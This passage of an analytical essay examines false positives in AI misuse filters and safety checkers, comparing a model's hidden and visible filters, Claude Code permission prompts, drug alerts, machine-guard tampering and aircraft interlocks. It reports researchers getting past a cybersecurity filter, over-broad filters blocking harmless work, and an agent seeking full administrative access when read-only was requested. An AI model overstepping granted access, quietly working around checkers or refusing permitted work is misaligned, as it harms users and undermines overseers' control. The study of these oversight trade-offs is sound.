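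The filter on AI development caused a larger dispute. In the system card passage quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic announced that it would make Fable 5's answers less effective, for example by modifying the prompt or adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran. Fable 5 would not notify the user or switch to another model. Anthropic estimated that the affected traffic, 0.03% of the total, was concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations (quoted in thezvi, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

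Futurism reports that one organisation complained about filters on its research into running models on graphics chips, and that other researchers accused Anthropic of quietly restricting their accounts. Anthropic apologised and told Fortune that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". By June 11 it had revised the system card, and requests about frontier AI development now triggered a visible fallback, as requests in the other filtered categories did. In a second post, Willison (2026) welcomed the change but argued that Anthropic should drop this category of refusals.

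A day later, Anthropic suspended access to the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that on June 12 the US government applied export controls to the model, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the cybersecurity filter. The order barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic could not check nationality in real time.

Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, even though Anthropic considered the original problem minor. By the company's account, the technique had given access only to routine defensive work. In its tests, several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, found the same software flaws that Fable 5 had found for the Amazon researchers.

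The biology filter, by contrast, became less strict. On August 7, Anthropic announced an update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. It had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier. Most questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now reach Fable 5. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

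Fable 5.1 followed on September 1 with a more fine-grained cybersecurity filter. It lets users search for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs. Attackers are more likely to need to search compiled programs because they often don't have the source code.

In November, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies should slow down enough to build the technology safely. He also announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause's stated purpose is to let safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development.

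### How many harmless requests the filters stop

Anthropic's launch figure was that the filters interrupted less than 5% of sessions. This figure doesn't separate harmless sessions from harmful ones, so it isn't a false positive rate. But since almost all sessions are presumably harmless, the filters interrupted at most about 5% of the harmless ones.

Most of those interruptions were probably mistakes. Suppose the filters triggered in exactly 5% of sessions, one session in 1,000 was a real attempt at misuse, and the filters caught every such attempt. Then 98% of the sessions with a fallback would have been harmless.

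An average over all users also doesn't show how unevenly blocks are distributed. A filter that selects by subject rarely affects a novelist but may interrupt a security researcher several times a day. The hidden restriction was even more concentrated. If the affected organisations sent an average amount of traffic, Anthropic's estimates imply that it would have weakened the responses to roughly 30% of their requests. The share would be lower if they were unusually heavy users, as AI developers may be.

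The August update gives a better idea of the launch filter's precision. If the new biology classifier catches every harmful request that the old one caught, at least 85% of the old one's fallbacks were unnecessary. Anthropic verified only that the new classifier would "generally" trigger on harmful and dual-use research, so some of that 85% could be harmful requests that now get through.

Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if it did not intend the block. The term as used here also covers intended blocks on harmless work, such as a block on a tester who has a client's permission to attack the client's network. Anthropic's filter is designed to block such testers, so the company could eliminate every false positive by its own count and still block all of them.

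To test Fable 5.1's filter, Anthropic sampled security-related traffic from two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. The filter blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's had, but more than the filters on Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, two less capable models. Anthropic deliberately gave the more capable model a wider "safety margin", its term for the probably harmless requests it blocks as a precaution. Fable 5.1's filter also reached the ceiling of a separate test on harmful requests, but filters of different quality can all reach that ceiling, so the result is weak evidence that the filter reduced wrongful blocks without missing more harmful requests.

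The design of the filter explains some of the odder complaints. On Fable 5.1, a probe of the model's internal activity screens all traffic and passes anything related to cybersecurity to a second model, which helps decide whether to block. Opus 5 has a similar filter, and according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, it checks everything the model reads, including files and search results. A user can therefore trigger the filter with text that somebody else wrote.

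Misuse filters from other companies also make frequent mistakes. Meta's Llama Guard 3 has a 9% false positive rate, but that was measured on hand-picked cases, many of them probably borderline, so it can't be compared with a rate measured on everyday sessions.

### Downgrades that users cannot detect

The hidden restriction was also a veto because, like a visible fallback, it denied users the stronger model's full help and they could not lift it. It differed from an ordinary veto in what users got instead.

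A researcher who gets a refusal still has their original code and knows to look for help elsewhere, but one who gets a deliberately weakened answer may build it into a training system, spend money running it and conclude that a sound idea has failed. Modifying the prompt goes further, because the model then answers a request that the user didn't make. In Ligatti and colleagues' theory of monitors, this is editing, not halting, and a monitor that edits must leave permitted behaviour unchanged. A filter that makes mistakes can't meet that requirement. When the hidden restriction affected a harmless request, it damaged legitimate work and gave the user no reason to check it.

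Anthropic had disclosed the policy, though in a document more than 300 pages long. Users could know that some requests would get weaker answers, but they could not tell whether their own had. This uncertainty affected many more people than the 0.03% figure suggests. Anyone working near the restricted area who got a poor answer had to consider whether the model had made an ordinary error or Anthropic had weakened the response. A notice on each affected request would have removed that doubt for users whose answers had not been weakened.

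Anthropic made its filters for cyberattacks and biological weapons visible from the start. The best argument for secrecy, that a notice helps people get past a filter by telling them which attempts have failed, applies at least as strongly to those filters. In more than 1,000 hours of attempts for a reward, outside testers found no general way around Anthropic's safeguards, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Secrecy was evidently not essential for the risks with the highest stakes, so it is hard to defend for a risk whose severity Anthropic calls uncertain.

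When Anthropic reversed its decision, its spokesperson warned Fortune that users might see more false positives and called the safeguards a complex technical challenge. Visible safeguards could produce more false positives for at least two reasons. If notices help people find the filter's boundary, the provider has to block more requests to keep the same protection, including more harmless ones. Anthropic also replaced the measure within two days, which left little time to refine a classifier for its new role.

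Visible filters would draw more complaints than hidden ones even if they made the same number of errors, because users can report only the errors they notice. This is an advantage. Anthropic says it relies on feedback to improve its safeguards, and Palmiotti and Suiche could object in public only because Fable 5 notified them of the blocks. With a hidden filter, the provider would have to find its own mistakes by examining traffic and would face less outside pressure to correct them.

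### Whether a fallback justifies blocking more

Anthropic argues that an answer from Opus 4.8 is a far better experience than a refusal from Fable 5. If so, a wrongful block does less harm, so the provider can block requests that are less likely to be harmful under the cost rule.

Falling back to a weaker model can be justified when a flagged request is less likely to be harmful than a refusal would require, but how much less likely depends on how useful the weaker model is to an attacker. For example, say a refusal does 1 unit of harm to a harmless user, a fallback does 0.2 units, and a harmful request does 1,000 units if the stronger model answers it. Refusing is then worthwhile if at least about one flagged request in 1,000 is harmful. If the weaker model is useless to attackers, falling back is worthwhile at about one in 5,000. But if an attacker can do 80% of the damage with the weaker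 model, the fallback prevents only 200 units of harm, and the threshold returns to about one in 1,000. A fallback therefore justifies a lower threshold only if the weaker model preserves a larger share of the stronger model's usefulness for harmless users than for attackers.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Anthropic appears to choose the weaker model for this reason. It now sends flagged biology requests to Opus 5, which it considers less dangerous than Fable 5 in that field. On most interfaces, however, it sends Fable 5.1's flagged cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8. It also sends Opus 5's flagged cybersecurity requests there. Fable 5.1's classifiers fired consistently in all of Anthropic's cyber capability tests, so the company concludes that the public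 version gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 does.

The same comparison counts against the filter for the requests behind the June suspension. Opus 4.8 could find the flaws in the Amazon report, and the new classifier sends such requests to Opus 4.8. Unless that model's own safeguards stop them, the fallback prevents almost none of the harm those requests could do. Anthropic defends the filter on the grounds that it also blocks a wide margin of harmless requests, so many ways around it reach only those and not the dangerous ones. That may be right, but it depends on how often a technique that gets harmless requests through also works for dangerous ones, which the test on the requests behind the suspension did not measure.

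The effect on harmless users varies just as much. Someone who asks about a blood test probably loses little when Opus answers instead. Fable 5's lead over Anthropic's other models is largest on long and complex tasks, so a user can lose a great deal from a fallback partway through a large programming job. For a biologist whose work requires the stronger model, a fallback may be little better than a refusal. Developers who haven't arranged a fallback get a refusal, which their software has to handle.

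A milder sanction also makes it easier for a provider to block too much. If a fallback does a fifth as much harm to a user as a refusal, imposing it on five times as many harmless requests does the same total harm. Each user loses only a little, so few have a strong reason to complain, and the provider may underestimate the total.

Anthropic's strongest defence of the broad launch filter is that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would, by its estimate, have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. Biologists still got answers from Opus 4.8, as they would have during a delay, and they could use the new model for everything else. The broad filter therefore left few users worse off than a later release would have.

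The defence weakens with time, because the filter should then be compared with the best one the provider could have built since launch. Anthropic took about two months to narrow the biology filter, roughly the delay it had wanted to avoid. The filter on professional biology remains, and it should now be compared with a system that could tell a vaccine laboratory from a weapons programme.

In November, Anthropic chose to pause instead. Holding back a model denies it to the whole public, including the large majority who would never trigger a filter, so it restricts harmless users more than a broad filter with a fallback does. But it also protects against harmful requests that a filter would miss and so fail to send to the weaker model.

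## How false positives shift real authority

Users of Fable 5 cannot lift a block themselves. With most other checkers, someone can: a doctor can dismiss a drug alert, a programmer can approve a blocked command, and an administrator can rewrite a rule. But the right to lift a block gives little control to someone who has no time to check whether the block was correct, and frequent false blocks leave less time to check each one.

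### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board but limited control of it, and top executives often approve their divisions' projects without examining them.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate can carry out one project or none. The projects look alike until someone investigates, and at least one would do serious damage, so neither party wants to choose blindly. The superior learns what every project is worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. Each can raise that probability by putting in more effort. An informed superior picks her favourite project, which is worth B to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own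 favourite, which is worth αB to her on average. The number α is above 0 and at most 1, and it measures how well his interests match hers. She accepts his proposal because it is better for her than doing nothing or guessing. Before the cost of investigating, her expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB.

The first term covers the cases she decides on the merits, and the second covers those in which she keeps formal authority but he has real authority. A superior with too many activities to supervise has a low E, and she approves many projects she would have rejected if she had looked into them. Urgent decisions have the same effect.

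Suppose a checker blocks 400 actions a week, and a reviewer may lift any block but has time to examine only 40, so E is 0.1. These numbers are illustrative, and Aghion and Tirole wrote about people in companies, not software. If a block stands until the reviewer lifts it, she decides 40 cases on the merits and the checker in effect decides the other 360, although she has formal authority over all 400.

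False positives lower E. With the branch checker's error rates and one harmful action in 1,000, about 69 of the 400 blocks would be correct and 331 would be wrong. Halving the false positive rate would cut the weekly total to about 234 blocks, so the same 40 examinations would cover 17% of them instead of 10%. The number of wrong blocks that nobody examines would fall by more than half, from about 298 to 137. Each false positive obstructs someone and takes up time the reviewer could have spent correcting another.

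If she approves the 360 blocked actions she has no time to examine, they go ahead and the blocked party has the real authority. Frequent false positives can therefore shift authority in two directions, depending on how hard it is to override a block. People stop paying attention to a checker that is easy to override, so it loses influence even over the cases it gets right. If overriding is hard, people and agents plan around what passes, and control moves to whoever sets the thresholds and grants the exceptions.

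### Drug alerts that doctors dismiss

Doctors can usually dismiss an ordinary drug alert by clicking and giving a reason. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Many of these overrides were justified. *Quality of Decision Support in Computerized Provider Order Entry* (Carli and colleagues, 2018) reviewed studies of the alerts' positive predictive value, the share of alerts that were correct, and found values from 8% to 83%, mostly between 20% and 40%. The highest values came from systems that considered the patient's other illnesses or laboratory tests.

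The table lists three studies of drug interaction alerts in this order: *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013), *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, and *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023).

| Setting | Alerts | Overridden | Later review of the overrides |
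|---|---|---|---|
| Primary care practices linked to two Harvard hospitals, 2009–2011 | 24,849 | 60.2% | 68.2% of 496 sampled overrides were appropriate |
| Large teaching hospital, 2019–2021 | 38,409 rated very severe | 88.2% | Pharmacists recommended a change in 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed |
| Hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, 2020 | 7,098 | 92.2% | – |

### When a high override rate shows good judgement

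Doctors who override most alerts may be right to do so. As with approvals of permission prompts, the rate alone cannot show whether they are. If 30% of alerts are correct, a doctor with perfect judgement overrides 70% of them, the same rate as a doctor who dismisses 70% at random.

The teaching hospital's figures support the objection. Its system rated all 38,409 alerts very severe, yet pharmacists who reviewed overrides seldom saw a reason to change the prescription. The system checked for interactions over too long a period and did not use patient information that would have ruled some of them out, so doctors who dismissed the resulting false alerts were correcting the system's mistakes.

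Other results are less reassuring. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 63.4% to 100% for allergy alerts, but from 27% to 87.5% for alerts about kidney function and from 0% to 95% for drug interactions. Some of that spread may be because each research team wrote its own criteria. All five studies that examined harm to patients reported more adverse drug effects from inappropriate overrides.

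Slight and colleagues studied a hospital group that had already removed many unimportant alerts from its system. Doctors still overrode 60.2% of the remaining alerts, and reviewers judged 31.8% of the sampled overrides inappropriate because they exposed patients to dangers such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure. The sample came from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so typical doctors may have done better. If the same share of all overrides was inappropriate, and every alert that doctors accepted was correct, then doctors overrode about a third of the alerts they should have heeded, and the checker kept most of its authority.

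An alert can lose influence even when the override is appropriate. In 121 of the appropriate overrides, the doctor acknowledged a real need for monitoring and dismissed the alert by selecting "will monitor as recommended". According to the patients' records, the doctors did the monitoring in only 35.5% of these cases.

### Machine guards that workers defeat

Safety guards on factory machines are formally much stricter than drug alerts. A guard may stop a machine whenever its door is open, and employers in Germany have a duty to prevent workers from disabling or bypassing it. But workers often find that easy to do, so a formal hard stop can have little real authority.

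The best-known figure comes from *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), which reported that about 37% of the guards on metalworking machines in Germany were permanently or temporarily defeated. The researchers got this figure by averaging people's estimates rather than by counting guards. They asked 940 people, about two-thirds of them inspectors or safety specialists and the rest participants in training courses, what percentage were defeated "in your opinion". Safety specialists who worked inside companies put it at just under a third. The questionnaire is available with the full report from DGUV, the German Social Accident Insurance. An English press release from DGUV misreported the figure as a share of machines rather than guards.

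The International Social Security Association (ISSA) cites enquiries by German and Swiss accident insurers that found tampering to be very widespread, but it gives only the German percentage. The newer survey, in DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, covers 2020 to 2022. Its 839 respondents, whom DGUV recruited through trade fairs, journals and social media, estimated that workers had defeated guards on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10% and temporarily on 17.2%. This survey covered many industries, while the earlier one, also based on estimates, covered metalworking. For wood and metal firms, the English edition gives 39.6%, but the German edition, *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen*, gives 29.6%, so it is unclear whether tampering has become less common in metalworking.

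The 2006 study also recorded 202 individual machines with defeated guards. According to the full report from DGUV, defeating a guard took about 12 minutes on average. On 30% to 40% of the machines where workers had defeated the guard for automatic operation or setup, there was no safe way to do the job with the guard working. In 69% of cases, workers who defeated a guard for a special task left it defeated for normal operation. Operators rated the resulting danger at 2.5 on a six-point scale, while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.2. A guard that obstructed one necessary task therefore often lost its authority over other tasks, including those where it would have protected the worker.

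ISO 14119, an international standard for interlocked guards, treats such behaviour as a predictable response to incentives. Users of the standard go through a machine's tasks and operating modes and ask what a worker would gain by defeating the guard in each. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* describes how four companies tried a version with 72 possible incentives. For each task, the safety staff marked the incentives that applied, and the tool rated the likelihood of bypassing from low to high. On one company's conveyor, the likelihood was high for clearing a jam but moderate for the weekly cleaning, although the same enclosure protected the worker during both.

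One of the 72 incentives is a guard that gives false alarms or trips without cause. None of the four companies marked it for any task, but all four marked the need to remove the guard for work such as adjustment or troubleshooting. This fits DGUV's later survey, in which 63.3% of respondents named troubleshooting and clearing faults as work for which people often defeat guards. *Playing Dangerously with Fire* (Hofmann, 2022) similarly attributes most tampering to guards that don't suit the way people operate the machine.

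When workers bypass a machine's safety guard, that is only partial evidence of false positives. Reaching into a running machine to adjust it is often dangerous, so the guard may be correct to stop it. The problem is that workers have no permitted way to do necessary work, such as running the machine in a slow mode with the door open. A checker can lose its authority by blocking correctly if it leaves people no other way to finish the job.

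### Claude Code users who turn the prompts off

When Claude Code asks the user to approve each command, the user corresponds to Aghion and Tirole's overloaded superior and the agent to the subordinate. The user has formal authority over every command, but the agent has real authority over those the user approves without reading.

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it had reported earlier. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which shows that people who accept nearly every command are still willing to refuse the agent. It doesn't show that they would catch more dangerous commands if they saw fewer prompts, because a user may reject a harmless plan to get a better one. The experiment in which paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands is stronger evidence of inattention.

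Users' settings are stronger evidence than their approvals. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. According to Anthropic, 5% had a rule that allows any shell command, and another 43% had rules that are nearly as permissive in practice. At some point, 62% of users had turned the prompts off altogether or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

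Some of these choices may be sensible. A user who has approved the same test command a hundred times loses little by exempting it, and a user working in an isolated environment may not need prompts at all. But a rule that allows arbitrary code also allows commands the user has never seen, so it can't be based on a judgement about particular commands. A user who sets such a rule has given the agent the authority that the prompts were supposed to protect.

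### Wrong blocks and too many questions

Claude Code prompts users based on a command's type, without any checker having judged the command suspicious. Users who stop reading these prompts are reacting to how many there are, whereas a doctor who stops reading drug alerts may have learned that most of them are wrong. Better accuracy reduces wrong blocks, but a system that prompts users too often has to prompt them less, even if every prompt is reasonable.

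Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate several possible causes of alert fatigue using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The records contained more than a million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any one reminder for each additional reminder per visit. They were also 10% less likely to accept one for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients and visits made no clear difference. The quantity and quality of the reminders therefore seemed to matter, while a heavy workload in itself did not.

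The study has weaknesses for this purpose. The researchers could not judge a million reminders one by one, so they used repetition as a stand-in for uselessness, but a repeated reminder may well be correct. They also compared clinicians without changing what anyone received. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so acceptance had little room to fall further, which made it hard to detect what lowered it.

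Familiarity alone may matter less than people suppose. Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders and found no steady decline in acceptance. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 Australian junior doctors. The doctors described becoming desensitised, and one compared dismissing alerts to "whack-a-mole", but many did not feel tired by alerts they recognised and dismissed at once. Others found it more tiring to work out what an unfamiliar alert meant. Ignoring a checker and being fatigued by it can therefore each happen without the other.

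Wearable monitors in hospitals also produce both false alarms and true alarms that staff can do nothing about. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review, found mainly negative effects in 30 of the 48 studies that examined alerts. Staff who received many alarms of either kind began to ignore the alarms and in some cases switched them off.

Improving a checker's accuracy seems to restore some of its authority. Slight and colleagues compare their 60% override rate with a rate of about 90% in an earlier study of a system that warned doctors too readily. The two systems had different users, so other differences may explain part of the gap. Removing false positives also reduces the number of questions, as it did for the reviewer with 400 blocks. An experiment could separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of fewer alerts by giving some people fewer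 alerts of the same accuracy and others the same number of more accurate alerts.

### Changing a request to suit the checker

When a checker is hard to override, people have a reason to change what they ask for or how they describe it. Aghion and Tirole's theory similarly predicts that a subordinate whose interests differ enough from his superior's may tell her less when she has formal authority, because she could use the information to overrule him. If their interests are close, her authority may encourage him to tell her more.

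There is much less evidence that people do this with checkers than that they ignore them. Some of it comes from drug alerts that require a reason. "Will monitor" was among the most common reasons in the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, and Alanazi and colleagues found that doctors in Medina gave it for a third of their overrides. Some doctors in Slight and colleagues' sample didn't keep that promise, which suggests that some choose that reason because it gets them past the alert. Some also reported that a patient had already tolerated a combination of drugs when the records contained no sign of it. A doctor whom Newton and colleagues interviewed said that nobody had explained how to respond, "so you just choose something that makes sense". But a doctor may sincerely intend to monitor a patient and then forget, and the records don't show whether that happened.

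Doctors can also appear to comply and then do what they had planned. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports that many doctors who had seemed to accept an alert later entered the same order again, so the researchers counted an order as an override if the doctor repeated it for the same patient within 48 hours. A hospital that counts only immediate responses would record these cases as successes for the checker, so its log can overstate the checker's authority. But because these doctors still got their original order, the cases don't show that a burdensome block changes people's plans.

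Hard stops would be a better test. The hospital group that Slight and colleagues studied has one for its most dangerous drug combinations, which requires the doctor to discontinue one drug before ordering the other. The published analysis covers only alerts that doctors could override, so it doesn't show how often the hard stop led to better treatment, a delay or a changed entry in the record.

For agents, the evidence is better within a single task. OpenAI's Codex and some of the airline agents found a permitted route after a refusal. Anthropic describes a case in which a user asked Claude for read-only access to billing records and Claude tried to take a role with full administrative control. After the block, Claude either found a narrower route or checked with the user. The checkers' designers wanted these changes.

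An agent could also learn to avoid useful steps that a checker often blocks, and its results would then look safe while its work got worse. The airline tests hint that this would be hard to detect. With Yu and colleagues' gate, the agent made only a third as many changes as before, but the count doesn't show how much of the drop came from the gate refusing changes and how much from the agent no longer trying to make them. To measure adaptation, researchers would need to compare what agents propose before and after they have worked with a checker, but the studies described here mainly measure what passes.

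There is even less evidence about how users respond to misuse filters. Anthropic's published figures don't cover how many users reword a blocked request, split it up, drop it or take it to another company.

### Who gains control over the exceptions

It is easier to document who can change a checker's rules. At the teaching hospital, one combination of blood-thinning drugs produced 49.8% of the very severe alerts. Whoever could rewrite the rule for that combination could settle about 19,000 alerts with one decision, while a doctor could only dismiss them one at a time. In the Harvard-linked practices, a committee approves about 5,000 interaction rules, and a rule's level determines whether a doctor may override it.

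In factories, supervisors often hold this power without any formal right to it. Half of the respondents to DGUV's later survey knew of a superior who was aware of a defeated guard. In companies where managers tolerated defeated guards, respondents estimated that 33% of machines had them, compared with 22.9% where managers did not. These figures don't prove that tolerance causes the difference, because managers may tolerate the practice partly because it is already common. Still, a worker who knows that the supervisor won't object is in practice exempt from the written rule.

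Both shifts happened in Claude Code. Users first took real authority away from its approval prompts by accepting them reflexively, exempting whole classes of command or turning the prompts off. Anthropic responded with auto mode, which sets aside the broadest of those exemptions, and then made it the default. Administrators can now set the default for their whole organisation or disable auto mode. Garner Health, a customer, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees to stop relying on manually maintained lists of permitted commands.

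Users still have the formal right to leave auto mode unless their organisation has removed it. But Anthropic and the administrators write the classifier's rules, and the wording of those rules now determines which commands run in most sessions that stay in the default mode. A user can clear a single block they disagree with, but only the people who write the rules can prevent the same mistake for everyone else.

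## Interlocks that overrule pilots

The people who approve an agent's commands usually have no training for the job and can take as long as they like over each answer. Pilots are trained, present and personally at risk, yet designers sometimes let a machine overrule them. The machines in the four cases below had different kinds of power. At Warsaw, an airliner's landing logic had a veto and withheld something the pilots had asked for. The systems on the F-16 and the Boeing 737 MAX could suppress or oppose the pilot's commands and insert their own. The system at Überlingen could only give advice, so its authority depended on whether the rules required pilots to follow it.

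### Warsaw, 1993

On September 14, 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died.

An airliner slows down on the runway with wheel brakes, reverse thrust and ground spoilers, which are wing panels that reduce lift. Using reverse thrust or full spoilers in flight can cause a crash. In 1991, a thrust reverser deployed on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 as it climbed away from Bangkok, killing all 223 people on board. To prevent such deployments in flight, the A320 had an interlock that kept both devices off until sensors indicated that the aircraft was on the ground. The spoilers would extend only if the two main landing gear struts each carried at least 6.3 tonnes, or if the main wheels were turning at a speed equivalent to 72 knots. Reverse thrust depended only on the strut loads. The crew could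 not override the interlock, even though pilots may legally depart from the rules in an emergency.

The crew had heard that another aircraft had met windshear, a sudden change in the wind, and they approached faster than normal. A tailwind above the aircraft's 10-knot limit increased their ground speed. The right wheel touched down 770 metres along the runway, and the left wheel followed nine seconds and 755 metres later. The pilots had selected full reverse about four seconds after the first touchdown, so the lock withheld it for about five seconds.

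*Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (Leyman, 1996) modelled the landing and found that the lock would have delayed the braking sequence even if both wheels had touched down together, although popular accounts tend to treat the nine-second delay as the main cause of the crash. At 152 knots, the wings still supported 51.5 tonnes, which left only 7.3 tonnes on the wheels. The two struts needed about 12.5 tonnes between them to release the lock, and the aircraft would have taken about four seconds to slow down enough to put that weight on them. Spoilers normally put weight on the wheels by destroying the lift, but the interlock kept them from deploying until the weight was already there.

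According to Leyman, the wheel-speed condition failed because the tyres aquaplaned, sliding on a film of water instead of gripping the runway and spinning up. He describes the logic as requiring 72 knots at only one main wheel. It actually required that speed at both, but by his account even the wheel on the runway didn't reach it. Aquaplaning also delayed the wheel brakes, which had a separate wheel-speed condition and did not depend on the struts.

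Leyman calculated how far from the start of the runway the aircraft would have stopped if specific factors had been different. The aircraft had 2,830 metres available.

| Change | Stopping distance |
|---|---|
| None | 3,160 m |
| No delay to spoilers and brakes | 2,745 m |
| Airspeed no higher than the airline's limit | 2,700 m |
| No aquaplaning, and therefore no delay | about 2,350 m |
| Airspeed and tailwind at the airline's limits, wings level | 2,225 m |

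Any of these changes would have kept the aircraft on the runway, so Leyman sees little point in singling out one cause. The crew could also have abandoned the landing and tried again. Leyman had to estimate some aerodynamic figures, but his model closely reproduces the distance at which the real aircraft had slowed to 70 knots.

Requiring weight on both struts was stricter than requiring the aircraft to be on the ground, and it blocked a legitimate action, as overly strict tests do. A better test, used on the Airbus A330 and A340, was available. It requires only one main wheel and the nose wheel to be on the ground, and at Warsaw the nose wheel came down about three seconds after the right main wheel.

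Letting pilots override the interlock would have been a riskier fix. These pilots wrongly believed that both main wheels had touched down. Deploying the spoilers would still have been the right decision, but a pilot with the same false belief could deploy them while the aircraft was bouncing back into the air. Accident records also understate the interlock's benefits, because a landing on which it prevents such a mistake is seldom investigated.

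### The F-16's automatic recovery

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an F-16 that is about to hit the ground and returns control once the aircraft is clear. Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology* attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes in which the aircraft was undamaged before impact. Hard turns can make pilots lose consciousness or become disoriented, and a pilot concentrating on a target may not notice the ground.

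Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air Force Magazine that the F-16 had received six warning systems without any change in its accident rate per flight hour. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning. A conscious pilot can, but *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) explains that a warning has to come early enough for the pilot to react, and early warnings are often unnecessary, so pilots learn to ignore them. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) had already identified these nuisance warnings as the main limitation of the existing technology.

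Auto GCAS locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map and continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began immediately. In every recovery, the aircraft rolls until its wings are level, then pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. The system begins the recovery if the predicted path touches the terrain or its safety buffer.

Its designers set three requirements, in this order:

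1. Do no harm. The system must not cause an accident or exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot.
2. Do not interfere. Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets and keep close formation.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

When two requirements conflict, the higher-priority one prevails. If a recovery might cause harm or disrupt the mission, the system becomes inactive, even though the aircraft may then hit the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) lists some rules that follow from this order. The system must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a component it relies on has failed. With a faulty navigation unit, for example, it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

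### Why avoiding false alarms came before saving the aircraft

Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues (2011), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, likewise rank preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft, because pilots can turn the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot in a study expected pilots to turn it off after a single false recovery. The FAA VAIL Project's online *gcas introduction* adds that unnecessary recoveries could distract or disorient a pilot, which is itself dangerous.

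A false recovery disrupts a few seconds of flying, and it can also lead a pilot to switch the system off. Under the cost rule, the harm then includes the loss of every later rescue the system would have made for that pilot. The designers' order of priorities can therefore save more lives than one that puts preventing collisions first.

Genuine emergencies are also extremely rare. Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 aircraft since late 2014, or about one a year. To estimate the system's financial return, Griffin and colleagues assume that 600 aircraft each fly 300 hours a year, which would mean one rescue in about 180,000 flight hours. The system could make only one false recovery in that time if at least half of its recoveries are to be justified. This estimate is rough because the size of the fleet has changed and the count of rescues may be incomplete, but few classifiers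 come close to a false positive rate that low.

The designers achieved this by making the system wait. They measured "time available", the time left until the last moment when a recovery would still clear the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The researchers concluded that an alert pilot would have pulled up by the time 1.5 seconds remained. According to Air Force Magazine, the system acts with between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds left. A pilot still flying towards the ground at that point is almost certainly doing so unintentionally.

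Waiting this long leaves little margin for errors in the map or the predicted path. Pilots can switch from the normal setting to one with smaller buffers, which reduces nuisance recoveries in low-level flying but gives less protection. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* reports 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 test flights without a failure. If the tests were representative, the true failure rate is probably below about 0.2%.

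Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue in May 2016, when a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of nearly 9 g over Arizona. His aircraft fell from 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. An automatic voice warned him, and his instructor radioed three times for him to recover. During the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over without requiring the student's consent, which he could not have given, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

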